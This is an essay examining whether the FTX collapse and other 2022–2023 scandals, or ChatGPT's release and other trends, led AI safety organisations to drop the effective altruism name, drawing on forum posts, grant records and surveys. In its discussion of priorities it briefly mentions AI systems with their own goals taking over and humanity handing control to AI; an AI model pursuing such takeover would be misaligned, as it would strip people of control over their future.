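# Did scandals cause AI safety to separate from the effective altruism name?

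## Effective altruism, AI safety and the events of 2022 and 2023

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and a social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then try to do it. The movement's introductory page, *Find the best ways to help others*, starts from the premises that helping others matters, everyone deserves equal consideration, helping more is better than helping less, and resources are limited. The last premise matters most, because money spent on one cause cannot go to another. EA's members have therefore compared causes as different as malaria, factory farming and human extinction.

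The effective altruism (EA) movement built its institutions between 2007 and 2012. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. In 2012 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) as an umbrella organization for Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. When MacAskill wrote *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), about 3,500 people had taken the pledge and just over a thousand attended EA conferences each year. For 2022, TIME reported more than 6,000 conference attendees and at least 371 chapters in over 40 countries.

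AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. People disagree about its scope. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the field should cover every harm from AI systems, including bias and loss of privacy, but finds that people in the field often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. The narrower meaning matters more here because it describes the work that people in effective altruism funded and staffed.

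After 2022, many of the people and organisations working on AI safety stopped using the EA name. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay reposted on the movement's online forum, describes former effective altruists who now call themselves only "people working on AI safety", and compares the shift to a tidal wave. One explanation is that a run of scandals, beginning with the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, made the name a liability. Judging that claim requires knowing how AI safety and EA became connected.

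### How AI safety came to depend on EA

Ideas first linked effective altruism to AI safety. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Together, these ideas give effective altruism, a movement that compares causes, a reason to care about AI. If the future could hold vastly more people than the present, even a small cut in the chance of extinction may outweigh a great deal of good done today, and advanced AI is one possible cause of extinction. The paper *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk as foundations of the field.

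Recruits came through EA's institutions, and the same paper describes a typical path. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines smarter than people), finds the online forums, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job at a company that builds language models. Careers advice, forums, forecasting and prize competitions helped people along that path. Much of the research also happened outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers who worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths.

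Money came largely from donors inside the movement. The biggest was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures set up together and that was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In 2022 the Future Fund became a second large source, giving away money from the fortune of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried.

EA's other causes never depended on it as AI safety did. *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (Barnes, 2023) drew this contrast in diagrams, and a reader responded by quoting MacAskill. He had written that global health and farm animal welfare had movements working on them independently of EA, whereas AI safety was "more homegrown". Another reader roughly estimated that EA spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, while the world spent nearly $70 billion on development assistance for health. EA's share was therefore a little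 over half of one per cent. In the same discussion, David Manheim thought "high hundreds" had been a fair estimate of the whole AI safety workforce in early 2023.

Concern about AI is older than EA. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* dates the community around these concerns to the early 2000s, before the Centre for Effective Altruism existed, and Nick Bostrom was arguing about future technologies on internet mailing lists in the 1990s. EA added the institutions that let people make a career of this concern, and in 2022 there were hardly any others. A malaria researcher who tired of EA could carry on with the same work, but someone working on AI risk had few other communities to join.

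MacAskill came to think that AI safety should have its own movement. He said the field was now big enough and getting enough attention to support one, and he feared that AI safety would otherwise "end up eating EA". Michael Plant, another participant in the discussion, expected the field to form its own ecosystem in time, much as students leave a university once they have learnt what they came for. Both gave reasons for some separation that did not depend on a scandal.

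### The scandals

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held a large quantity of a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, then the world's third-largest crypto exchange by volume. The withdrawals exposed a shortfall of about $8 billion in its accounts, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

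Bankman-Fried was EA's most famous donor and had close ties to the movement. When he was a student at MIT, MacAskill encouraged him to earn a lot of money so he could give it away. Nick Beckstead, who ran the Future Fund, also sat on the board of the British arm of Effective Ventures (EV), the federation of charities that housed CEA.

On 2 November 2023, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts at his fraud trial. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $11 billion. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* that he took over $8 billion of customers' money and defrauded investors of more than $1.7 billion and lenders of more than $1.3 billion. He had FTX's code altered so that Alameda could withdraw almost without limit,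 and spent the proceeds on investments, property and political donations, among other things. ABC News reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) that an appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon.

The verdict did not settle the questions that threatened the EA name: how much his EA associates should have noticed, and whether the movement's ideas had any part in what he did. Britain's charity regulator opened an inquiry into EV's British charity after the collapse, and *Regulatory inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* announced the inquiry on the EA Forum. It found no evidence of malfeasance, though at least one forum member concluded from the final report that the charity had lacked some basic controls.

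On 9 January 2023, two months after the bankruptcy, Bostrom posted *Apology for an Old Email*. He had done more than anyone to popularise the idea of existential risk. He had heard that somebody was searching the archive of the Extropians, a mailing list he had written to as a student. In the email, written 26 years earlier, he had used a racial slur and, as The Daily Beast reported, said he believed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The argument was about the apology, in which Bostrom called the email disgusting and rejected it completely, but declined to take a position on whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability, saying that the matter lay outside his expertise. Oxford University told the student newspaper Cherwell that it condemned the views in the email and was investigating. Bostrom later published an extract from the outcome,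 dated 10 August 2023, in which the investigators said that they did not consider him a racist and judged his apology sincere.

On 3 February, TIME published its report on sexual misconduct in EA (Future Perfect, *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct*, 2023). Seven women connected to EA described conduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault, much of it in the San Francisco Bay Area. TIME interviewed more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts against documents from the time and with people the women had told soon afterwards. It did not name the accused men. One of them, who co-led a shared house in San Francisco, denied the allegations against him. Julia Wise, CEA's community liaison, acknowledged that she received about 20 complaints a year, the mildest about uncomfortable remarks, but questioned whether the movement itself was to blame. Her team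 objected that the article misdescribed how the team handled such cases.

One of the cases in TIME's article led to formal findings. Within weeks, the board of EV's British arm, which included Zabel and Beckstead, disclosed that an "influential figure" in the article was Owen Cotton-Barratt, a fellow board member who had resigned on 11 February. The incident was more than five years old, and the woman had reported it to Wise in 2021. After a law firm investigated, the boards of EV found that Cotton-Barratt had on multiple occasions expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger and less influential women, and that in at least one case he had kept up unwanted contact after being asked to stop. They banned him from EV's activities for two years and found that Wise's team had made important but unintentional mistakes. Cotton-Barratt questioned the finding about unwanted contact but called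 the overall impression broadly accurate, and said that his actions had been wrong and harmful. The public evidence for the other accounts in the article is TIME's own corroboration.

Bloomberg followed on 7 March with more allegations. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, a forum post that quotes the article, includes the account of a woman who said that an AI researcher had committed sexual misconduct against her and who filed a police report. Bloomberg's article was about the rationalists, a Bay Area community that overlaps with EA and has long worried about AI. This complicates the idea that AI safety dropped the EA name to escape scandal. Bostrom was at least as much a founder of the study of AI risk as he was an EA figure, and some of the women who spoke to TIME and Bloomberg met the men they accused through AI research. Dropping the words "effective altruism"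 would put some distance between a laboratory or a think tank and Bankman-Fried, but would do much less to distance it from Bostrom or the misconduct allegations.

### ChatGPT and the nineteen-day gap

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free "research preview". The company had tuned a GPT-3.5 model for conversation using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The announcement was modest and emphasised the chatbot's tendency to give plausible but wrong answers. Within months, the general public was discussing AI and the danger that it could cause human extinction.

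On 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, WIRED published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, an attack by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru that linked the FTX scandal to AI safety. Gebru (2022) wrote that everyone was scrutinising EA over Bankman-Fried, but few had noticed its influence on AI research. An AI safety organisation that removed EA from its website over the next few months could have been reacting to the scandal or to the sudden public interest in its work, and its staff might not have been able to say which.

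Statistics do not get around this. Suppose that 60 in every 100 AI safety organisations described themselves as part of EA in October 2022, and 30 in every 100 did so a year later. (The figures are invented.) It is tempting to call this a before-and-after comparison for FTX and to blame the scandals for the 30-point fall. But October 2022 was also before ChatGPT, and October 2023 was also after it. The total change is a sum:

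change = S + C + I + T

Here S is the effect the scandals would have had alone, and C is the effect AI's rise to public attention would have had alone. I is the interaction, meaning any effect the two had together beyond the sum of their separate effects. T is the earlier trend, which would have continued anyway. The data give only the sum of these four unknowns, −30. That total is consistent with S = −30 and the rest at zero, with C = −30 and the rest at zero, or with a mixture such as −5, −10, −5 and −10.

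More precise dates are of limited help in separating the effects of FTX's collapse from those of ChatGPT's release, because organisations take months to settle how they describe themselves. A website that changed in March 2023 did so about four months after FTX fell and a little over three after ChatGPT came out. Only a reaction in the 19 days between the two events can be attributed to FTX with ChatGPT ruled out, and only a change before 11 November 2022 predates both. The later scandals are no easier to isolate, since the Bostrom email and the TIME and Bloomberg articles all appeared while interest in AI was rising. FTX's collapse also both embarrassed the movement and wiped out grants that AI safety groups had been counting on, so even a change that it certainly caused might owe more to lost money than to embarrassment.

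The claim that scandals caused the separation is therefore a claim about a counterfactual, a world in which ChatGPT appeared on schedule and FTX was an honest business. Nobody can observe that world, so the case has to rest on what rival explanations would lead one to expect in this one. There are five, and more than one may be true:

- The scandals made the EA name costly to carry, and AI safety's people and organisations put it down.
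- ChatGPT turned AI risk into a public concern, which brought in many people who had never passed through EA and had no reason to adopt its name.
- Policy work needs allies of every political colour, and a label that belongs to one small movement gets in the way even when its reputation is good.
- Funders, student groups and training programmes devoted to AI alone gave newcomers a way into the field that did not run through EA.
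- Academic machine learning developed an interest in safety for its own reasons, so that a researcher could work on the subject as ordinary computer science.

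## What separated, and what each explanation predicts

The five explanations compete only if they explain the same change, but "separation" can refer to several changes. An organisation might take the words "effective altruism" off its website but keep its EA-trained staff, its EA donors and the reasoning that first made it worry about AI. The name, the people, the money and the ideas therefore need to be measured separately, and each measure can be misleading in a different way.

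### The name

Separation can be measured by comparing the share of AI safety organisations that describe themselves as part of EA on their own public pages before November 2022 and now, but that share can fall without any organisation dropping the name. In an invented example, 60 of 100 organisations use the name, and another 100 are then founded that never adopt it. The share falls from 60% to 30%, although no organisation has removed the name. Scandals should mainly lead existing organisations to remove the name, whereas an influx of new organisations would lower the share without any removals, so the two need to be counted separately. Separate counts still wouldn't fully distinguish the explanations, because some founders may have avoided the name because of FTX.

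BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses in AI safety and has trained more than 10,000 people, grew out of EA Cambridge, a local EA group. EA Cambridge ran a well-known course on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. BlueDot Impact's *About us* now traces the organisation back to "reading groups at the University of Cambridge" in 2021 and leaves out EA. The search for a new name began before FTX fell. In a comment under *Announcing BlueDot Impact*, the launch post on the EA Forum, a founder recalled thinking about alternatives from the summer of 2021. The founder gave no reason there for wanting one, and a new organisation needs a name in any case. FTX's collapse might explain the apparent removal of EA from the website's history, but it cannot explain why the founders started looking for a new name.

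BlueDot's label also depends on the source. Somebody who read only its website would see a complete break from EA. But the exhibitors' listing at a 2024 EA conference put BlueDot Impact under "Effective Altruism Infrastructure", and the EA movement's own opportunities board recommends BlueDot's *The Future of AI Course* as a route to "increased engagement with EA".

MATS, a research training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, had no EA label to remove. It began as SERI MATS, under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The organisers advertised its second round on the EA Forum in spring 2022, months before FTX collapsed. They argued that many people could become alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, but were held back by ordinary obstacles such as a lack of contacts, peers or money. The advertisement mentioned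 EA only in the name of the Cambridge group whose course the organisers used as a benchmark for applicants. MATS now describes itself as an independent research and educational programme, again without mentioning EA. It still advertises on the EA Forum, where it invited applications for its winter 2027 cohort.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has a similar record. Dan Hendrycks, who has a doctorate in machine learning from Berkeley, founded it to promote safety among machine learning researchers. CAIS's *About Us*, which dates from around the time of its 2023 philosophy fellowship, names Nick Bostrom among the philosophers who helped develop the field but does not mention EA. Its current field-building page, which lists its courses, its scholarships and the workshop it ran in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, does not mention EA either. But on 30 May 2023, after all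 the scandals, CAIS posted its statement on the risk of extinction from AI under its own name on the EA Forum, where the *Center for AI Safety* page lists it.

Other organisations grew out of EA without its name. A former director of EA Switzerland came up with the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, now called Pivotal. Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities, spun off from CEA. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps in technical and policy skills, came out of a student group at France's Écoles Normales Supérieures. The movement's opportunities board still lists ML4Good's autumn 2026 bootcamps under *Effective altruism courses*. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley, has always had an academic name.

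These seven organisations are too few to represent the field and are not a random sample of it, but none has ever had "effective altruism" in its name. Pivotal dropped the words "existential risk" from its name, and so did MATS when it removed the Stanford initiative's name from its own. An explanation based only on embarrassment over FTX does not obviously predict that they would drop those words.

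### The people

To measure whether people separated from EA, one would count how many of an organisation's staff came through EA's groups, conferences and employers, and how many still take part. Growth can lower EA's share of staff even if nobody leaves. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most early employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, came from the AI safety community and that many came from EA. The company now has more than 5,000 employees. If 50 of a company's first 100 employees came from EA, and all 100 stay while it hires 4,900 people from outside EA, EA's share falls from half to one per cent.

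Some of effective altruism's best-known people now work on AI. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that studied the beliefs behind its choice of causes, with a special focus on advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. MacAskill now works at Forethought, and told Robert Wiblin in a February 2026 interview that he studies how to steer towards a good future. Moves like these show that effective altruism and AI safety still overlap among their most prominent people, but they are weak evidence about students who joined recently.

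Newcomers may well be different. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a retreat held by a former EA group that had taken a neutral name and kept roughly the same causes. Only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian or vegan, whereas the writer would have expected about 70% based on retreats before 2023. The audience responded to a talk on earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) as people outside the movement might. If that is typical, groups that changed their name have changed their membership too. But the writer calls the story fictionalised, so it is better treated as one observer's impression than as a count.

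A February 2026 survey provides numbers, but only for leaders. Its respondents were going to the Summit on Existential Security, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs for people the organisers described as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. Fifty-nine of them agreed to publish their answers. The guest list is evidence of a tie between AI safety and effective altruism, since leading figures in AI safety still came at CEA's invitation more than three years after FTX collapsed.

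For the same reason, the survey cannot show how much of the field remains close to EA. One critic complained that the guests shared the outlook of EA and of two offices where many of its members work, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The critic guessed that this group accounts for about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The organisers agreed that the guests leaned that way but thought this was fair for an event about existential risk. Another commenter named five other groups, including academic machine learning, campaigners for a pause in AI development and Anthropic, and an attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented. The questions covered risks, timelines and priorities, so the answers don't show how many respondents would call themselves effective altruists.

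### The money

The natural measure of financial separation is the share of an organisation's income that comes from EA donors and foundations. This share is hard to work out from grant records, as MATS again shows. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records $1,008,127 for the second cohort. In November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy gave $2,047,268 for the third. In June 2023 it gave $1,240,840 for the fourth, and it later added $2,641,368. That makes about $3.1 million for the two cohorts it backed in 2022 and at least $3.9 million afterwards.

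Someone searching these records for grants to MATS could miss all of them, because Open Philanthropy paid the money to two other charities that worked with the programme, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and AI Safety Support. It also filed the fourth cohort's grants under building a community concerned with global catastrophic risks and the rest under AI risk, so a total based only on its AI grants would be too low. BlueDot has raised $71 million, including $25 million in 2025, but those figures are not broken down by donor, so they do not show how much came from EA.

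EA money also went to organisations that never used the EA name. According to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* page, Open Philanthropy had given CHAI more than $17.1 million by June 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it almost $780,000, and the movement's own EA Funds had given more than $120,000. So five months before the scandals, the Berkeley centre had EA funding but nothing in its name that showed the connection.

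Money may soon also flow from AI to effective altruism. In August 2026, *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) described how stock market listings by Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies could enrich a movement still recovering from FTX. Anthropic went public that November. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) sorted its newly rich employees into avowed effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight" and the merely curious. Shultz has a point that self-description undercounts EA's influence, but if critics can count people who decline the label as secret members, denying membership can't lower the count.

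That November, Connor Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that EA is too entangled with the AI industry to restrain it and too willing to let AI systems take charge of the future, and called on humanists to lead instead. A later post, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026), describes EA as highly influential in both AI safety institutions and AI companies, especially Anthropic. If Williams is right, dropping the name has made EA's influence harder to see without reducing it much.

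The careers and grants above support that argument's claim about continuing ties. They do not show that EA, AI safety and the companies act as one bloc, and there is good evidence that they don't. Nolan describes prominent AI safety figures breaking with Anthropic before it went public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company over safety in September.

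AI safety has probably separated further from the EA name than from EA's people and money. BlueDot, MATS and CAIS present themselves to the public without the EA name, but EA institutions still advertise their courses or host their announcements, and kept funding MATS after the scandals. This gap is clearest among senior people and long-standing funders. It may be much smaller among newcomers, and CHAI's accounts show that in some places it was already wide before FTX collapsed.

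### The ideas

Concern about extinction is a poor marker of EA's ideas. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at big AI conferences. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or higher. EA is too small a movement to have led many of them to that view.

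Hendrycks, the founder of CAIS, shares the concern but rejects utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, which many effective altruists find attractive. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he warned that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Williams attacks a related belief, "handoverism", that humanity should hand control of its future to an all-powerful AI. Williams considers it mainstream within EA and quotes an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Even if that estimate is wrong, some of the people most worried about AI now define their position against EA's ideas.

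Priorities are a better marker, because EA's distinctive habit is to compare problems and ask where more effort would do the most good. The median guest at CEA's summit put the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. Yet the guests leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing the classic fear, a takeover by AI systems with goals of their own. Of the 59, 43 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. They also favoured more work on "better futures", which concerns how good the future will be, not only whether humanity survives. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three fields most in need of significantly more resources.

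*Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, an essay urging EA to broaden its work on AI, recommends a similar list, including the concentration of power and the character and welfare of AI systems. So among these leaders, EA's ideas and the priorities of AI safety still seem to move together. The event itself may partly explain the agreement. The critic of the guest list also complained that the organisers had put memos promoting the seizure-of-power agenda on the reading list. The organisers replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos came first, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

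The ideas have weakened among people further from the leadership. *The soul of EA is in trouble* criticizes a summary reading in BlueDot's curriculum for covering discrimination, copyright infringement and faulty self-driving cars before catastrophic risks. The writer had met people who finished the course apparently unaware of existential risk as a concern. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a similar forgetting of past strategy. Until about 2023, the AI safety community thought a worldwide pause was unlikely and planned for careful companies to reach advanced AI first, then use their lead to make it safe. A pause looked more achievable after ChatGPT alerted the public. Alexander writes that newer members do not know that anyone took the older plan seriously. Alexander attributes the change in strategy to ChatGPT, an explanation that does not depend on FTX.

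### What the five explanations predict

The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming it is the main cause. If two explanations have the same letter in a column, they predict the same thing, and that kind of evidence cannot distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Mechanism | Timing | Who leaves first | Reasons people give | Other EA causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandals | Fraud and misconduct make the name costly | From November 2022 through 2023 (a) | Organisations closest to FTX or to the people accused | The name puts people off (d), because of what EA figures did | Drop the name too |
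| ChatGPT and public concern | People arrive who never passed through EA | From early 2023, growing with public interest (a) | Few leave; newcomers never adopt the name (c) | The field has outgrown EA (e) | Keep the name (f) |
| Policy work | A small movement's label deters allies | With each push for laws, mostly from 2023 (a) | Lobbyists, think tanks and people seeking government posts | The name puts people off (d), because it marks a faction | Drop it where they lobby |
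| AI-only funding and groups | Newcomers find money, training and friends outside EA | As each programme opens, some before November 2022 (b) | Few leave; students never adopt the name (c) | The field has outgrown EA (e) | Keep the name (f) |
| Academic interest | Safety becomes ordinary computer science | Gradual, starting before November 2022 (b) | Few leave; academics never adopt the name (c) | None, because EA never came up | Keep the name (f) |

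Timing is the least useful column for changes in 2023, when the scandals, public interest and policy work all made separation more likely. It is more useful for changes before November 2022, which the scandals cannot have caused. BlueDot's search for a name is one such change, though a small one.

The order in which organisations dropped the EA name is more informative. If the scandals were the main cause, established organisations should have dropped it, starting with those that had accepted FTX's money or employed the people involved. If newcomers were the main cause, the old organisations could have kept calling themselves EA while new ones outnumbered them. The effects of public interest and AI-only programmes are much harder to tell apart, since a course fills up partly because people have read about AI in the news. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes part of the field's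 growth to the surge of interest that followed advanced language models, and part to deliberate efforts to recruit and train people.

The reasons people give for dropping the EA name should be treated with caution, because some are more flattering than others. "We need allies in both parties" is easier to say in public than "we were ashamed of our donors", though both can be true of the same person. *The soul of EA is in trouble* reports four justifications: the need for broad alliances, the speed of AI progress, a wish to cut ties after FTX, and the view that dropping the broader label was more honest because EA's programmes had always measured their success largely by how many people moved into AI. How people treat the old name may reveal more than the reasons they give. Someone who has merely outgrown EA has no reason to attack it, but the essay describes people who disparaged EA rather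 than just leaving it unmentioned. That fits the scandals, but it also fits policy work, where opponents can use the label against people.

The last column seems to offer the best test. A charity that distributes malaria nets had the same embarrassing association with Bankman-Fried as an AI safety group, but ChatGPT gave it no reason to change its name. If global health and animal welfare organisations also dropped the EA label after November 2022, the scandals would be the natural explanation.

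If only AI safety dropped the name, that would be weaker evidence, because the scandals could still have been the reason. Many charities in other fields belonged to older movements and never used the label, so they had no name to drop. The scandals may also have hurt AI safety more than they hurt malaria work. Gebru, for instance, accused EA of driving AI research towards harmful systems in the name of safety, a charge that no malaria charity had to answer.

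### Three meanings of "caused"

People who say that the scandals caused the separation may mean that the scandals were necessary for it, contributed to it, or only brought it forward. In the invented figures from earlier, the share of AI safety organisations that call themselves EA falls from 60% in October 2022 to 30% a year later. We can compare the three claims by imagining the same period without any scandals.

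If the scandals were necessary, the figure in a world without them stays at about 60%. If they contributed, it still falls but stops at a higher level, say 45%. If they brought the change forward, it is 45% in October 2023 and keeps falling to 30% by 2026. The second and third cases have the same figure in October 2023, so only figures from later years can distinguish them, by showing whether organisations would have reached the same point without the scandals. This matters for judging the scandals' lasting effect, because if they only brought the change forward, they didn't affect where the figure ended up.

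These meanings also differ when causes interact. In the earlier sum, the change was S + C + I + T, where S is the separate effect of the scandals, C is the separate effect of AI's rise to public attention, I is their interaction, and T is the earlier trend. Taking away the scandals removes S and I and leaves C + T. Suppose that S, C and T are all zero and I is −30, so that organisations drop the name only when it is disreputable and the public is paying attention to AI. Then the scandals and AI's rise to public attention were both necessary for the whole fall. The 30 points can't be divided between them, because removing either one would prevent the entire fall.

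Now suppose that S and C are each −30, T is zero, and I is +30 because an organisation can drop the name only once. The total is again −30, but either cause would have been enough alone. So the scandals would not have been necessary, even if every organisation that dropped the name did so on the day FTX went bankrupt.

Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A director's statement that FTX was the reason for dropping the name supports the claim that the scandals contributed, but the same director might have dropped it a year later anyway to win over a senator. Organisations that moved away from EA before November 2022 show that the scandals were not necessary in every case, but they don't show how many others would have followed without the scandals. The claim that the scandals brought the change forward requires evidence of how fast organisations were already dropping the name before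 FTX fell.

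## What was already changing before November 2022

Members of the effective altruism movement were complaining about its name years before FTX collapsed. If AI safety was already moving away from that name, part of the later separation came from this earlier trend, the T in the sum above.

### Members who declined the label

Jonas Vollmer (2021), who then ran EA Funds, one of the movement's grantmakers, argued against the name in *Some quick notes on "Effective Altruism"*, published on 24 March 2021. He thought that calling oneself an altruist seems to claim moral superiority, and that calling oneself effective implies that others are not. During a ballot campaign in Zurich, city officials asked him, unprompted, why he considered them ineffective. He also noted that the name covers a moral commitment, a set of ideas and a community, which makes it hard to agree with the ideas without seeming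 to join the group. The movement had grown from a few people discussing philosophy online into institutions that hoped to attract academics and policymakers, and its growth could be limited if the name put such people off. Vollmer therefore thought organisations should consider giving the name less prominence. He presented these points as intuition and anecdote, and said he would trust a well-run survey more.

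Vollmer wanted to rename the whole movement, including its work on malaria nets, and suggested "global priorities community", which is a different proposal from AI safety leaving the movement. The replies show that doubts about the EA name were older. One supporter recalled that the Global Priorities Institute was originally going to be called the EA Institute, until its founders looked for a more academically respectable name. An opponent had considered "global priorities" as a name for the community in 2015, while working at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and still feared that it would attract people who wanted power.

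Vollmer also reported that around half the participants at the 2019 Leaders Forum, who included key figures in EA, did not identify as effective altruists. The figure surprised Richard Ngo, who had written the curriculum for EA Cambridge's AGI safety course. Six days after Vollmer's post, Ngo (2021) published *What are your main reservations about identifying as an effective altruist?*, which asked people for their reasons. Vollmer then explained that the figure came from a show of hands that nobody had counted, after someone asked who identified with some other "-ism" but not with effective altruism. He said the true share might have been 30%. He added that those who didn't identify as effective altruists were not mainly the AI safety people, so this reluctance can't explain why AI safety in particular moved away.

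The answers to Ngo were mostly about modesty and independence. Michelle Hutchinson, who had been present in 2019, was happy to call herself a utilitarian because the word described her aims, but "effective altruist" felt self-aggrandising because she could not be sure she was altruistic, let alone effective. More than a year and a half before FTX collapsed, Habryka, who worked on the online forum LessWrong, said that identifying with EA had made him anxious about damaging the movement's reputation, and that he had needed at least two years of distance before he felt able to have new ideas again.

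In one answer, G Gordon Worley III described moving toward EA rather than away from it. He had once felt like an outsider because he cared about existential risk, while EA seemed to be about poverty and animals. By 2021 EA had taken up his cause and he no longer had reservations. So for at least some people worried about AI, the label had become easier to accept over the 2010s. In *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism*, Ngo describes himself as "EA-adjacent" in 2014, just before he got involved, so even that term could apply to someone moving toward EA.

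The thread shows that well-known members were openly declining the label in 2021 for reasons unrelated to fraud. Ngo had asked only for reservations, so the replies can't be used to judge how common any of this was.

### The case for leaving out altruism and the far future

In 2022 the debate turned from how the name sounded to whether AI safety needed the ideas behind it. On 11 February Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, published *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* (2022). His argument runs as follows:

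1. AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance.
2. Either figure, if correct, is enough under most reasonable moral views to justify spending a career on the problem.
3. Introductions to EA nevertheless ask newcomers to accept contested philosophy as well, such as the claim that future people matter as much as present ones.
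4. Every extra claim is another place to lose the listener, so the introduction should drop the philosophy and defend the probabilities.

Nanda did not identify as a longtermist, and said this made almost no difference to what he worked on. Some commenters objected that a large risk justifies a career only if there is a good plan for reducing it, and some people in the field thought that careless work on AI could make matters worse. Other commenters pointed out that factory farming is also important and neglected, so somebody already working on it would need more than a high estimate of the risk from AI to switch.

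Scott Alexander made a similar case on 6 April in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and concluded that unaligned AI might kill anyone then under about 50, along with everyone they knew. People can care about that without holding any view about people in the year 30,000. Counting only people alive now, Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through GiveWell's recommended charities. He thought that spending $30 million on preventing the apocalypse could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. He argued that philosophers who were moved by the far future should say so, but that everyone else would do better to talk about existential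 risk.

The best argument against both posts is in MacAskill's reply, where he preferred promoting goals to promoting means because means go out of date. Somebody recruited through fear of AI might lose interest if progress slowed, or might decide that aligned AI would be so good for people alive today that it was worth hurrying. He also doubted that the message would work. In surveys by the research group Rethink Priorities, AI came last among about ten risks that the public wanted government to prepare for, and many people on Twitter seemed to hate the idea. MacAskill was writing before ChatGPT was released, and his doubts suggest that the direct pitch was much harder to make in the summer of 2022 than it would have been a year later.

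Neither Nanda nor Alexander proposed dropping the EA name. A co-founder of the EA chapter at Microsoft did so on 31 August 2022, ten weeks before FTX's bankruptcy, in a post titled *Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement*. The post starts from Alexander's point that if AI or a pandemic might kill you and your family, wanting to prevent it is ordinary self-preservation, which is not what most people mean by altruism. The co-founder argued that the EA name therefore turns away both people who would work against extinction for reasons other than concern for future generations and people who want to help the poor but are put off by longtermism. The co-founder thought the name had suited the movement in 2011, when its members were mostly concerned with extreme poverty, and proposed two remedies. EA could find an umbrella name and keep "effective altruism" for one part,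 as Google did when it created Alphabet, or preventing extinction could become a separate movement that offered money, status and an important job to people with no interest in moral philosophy.

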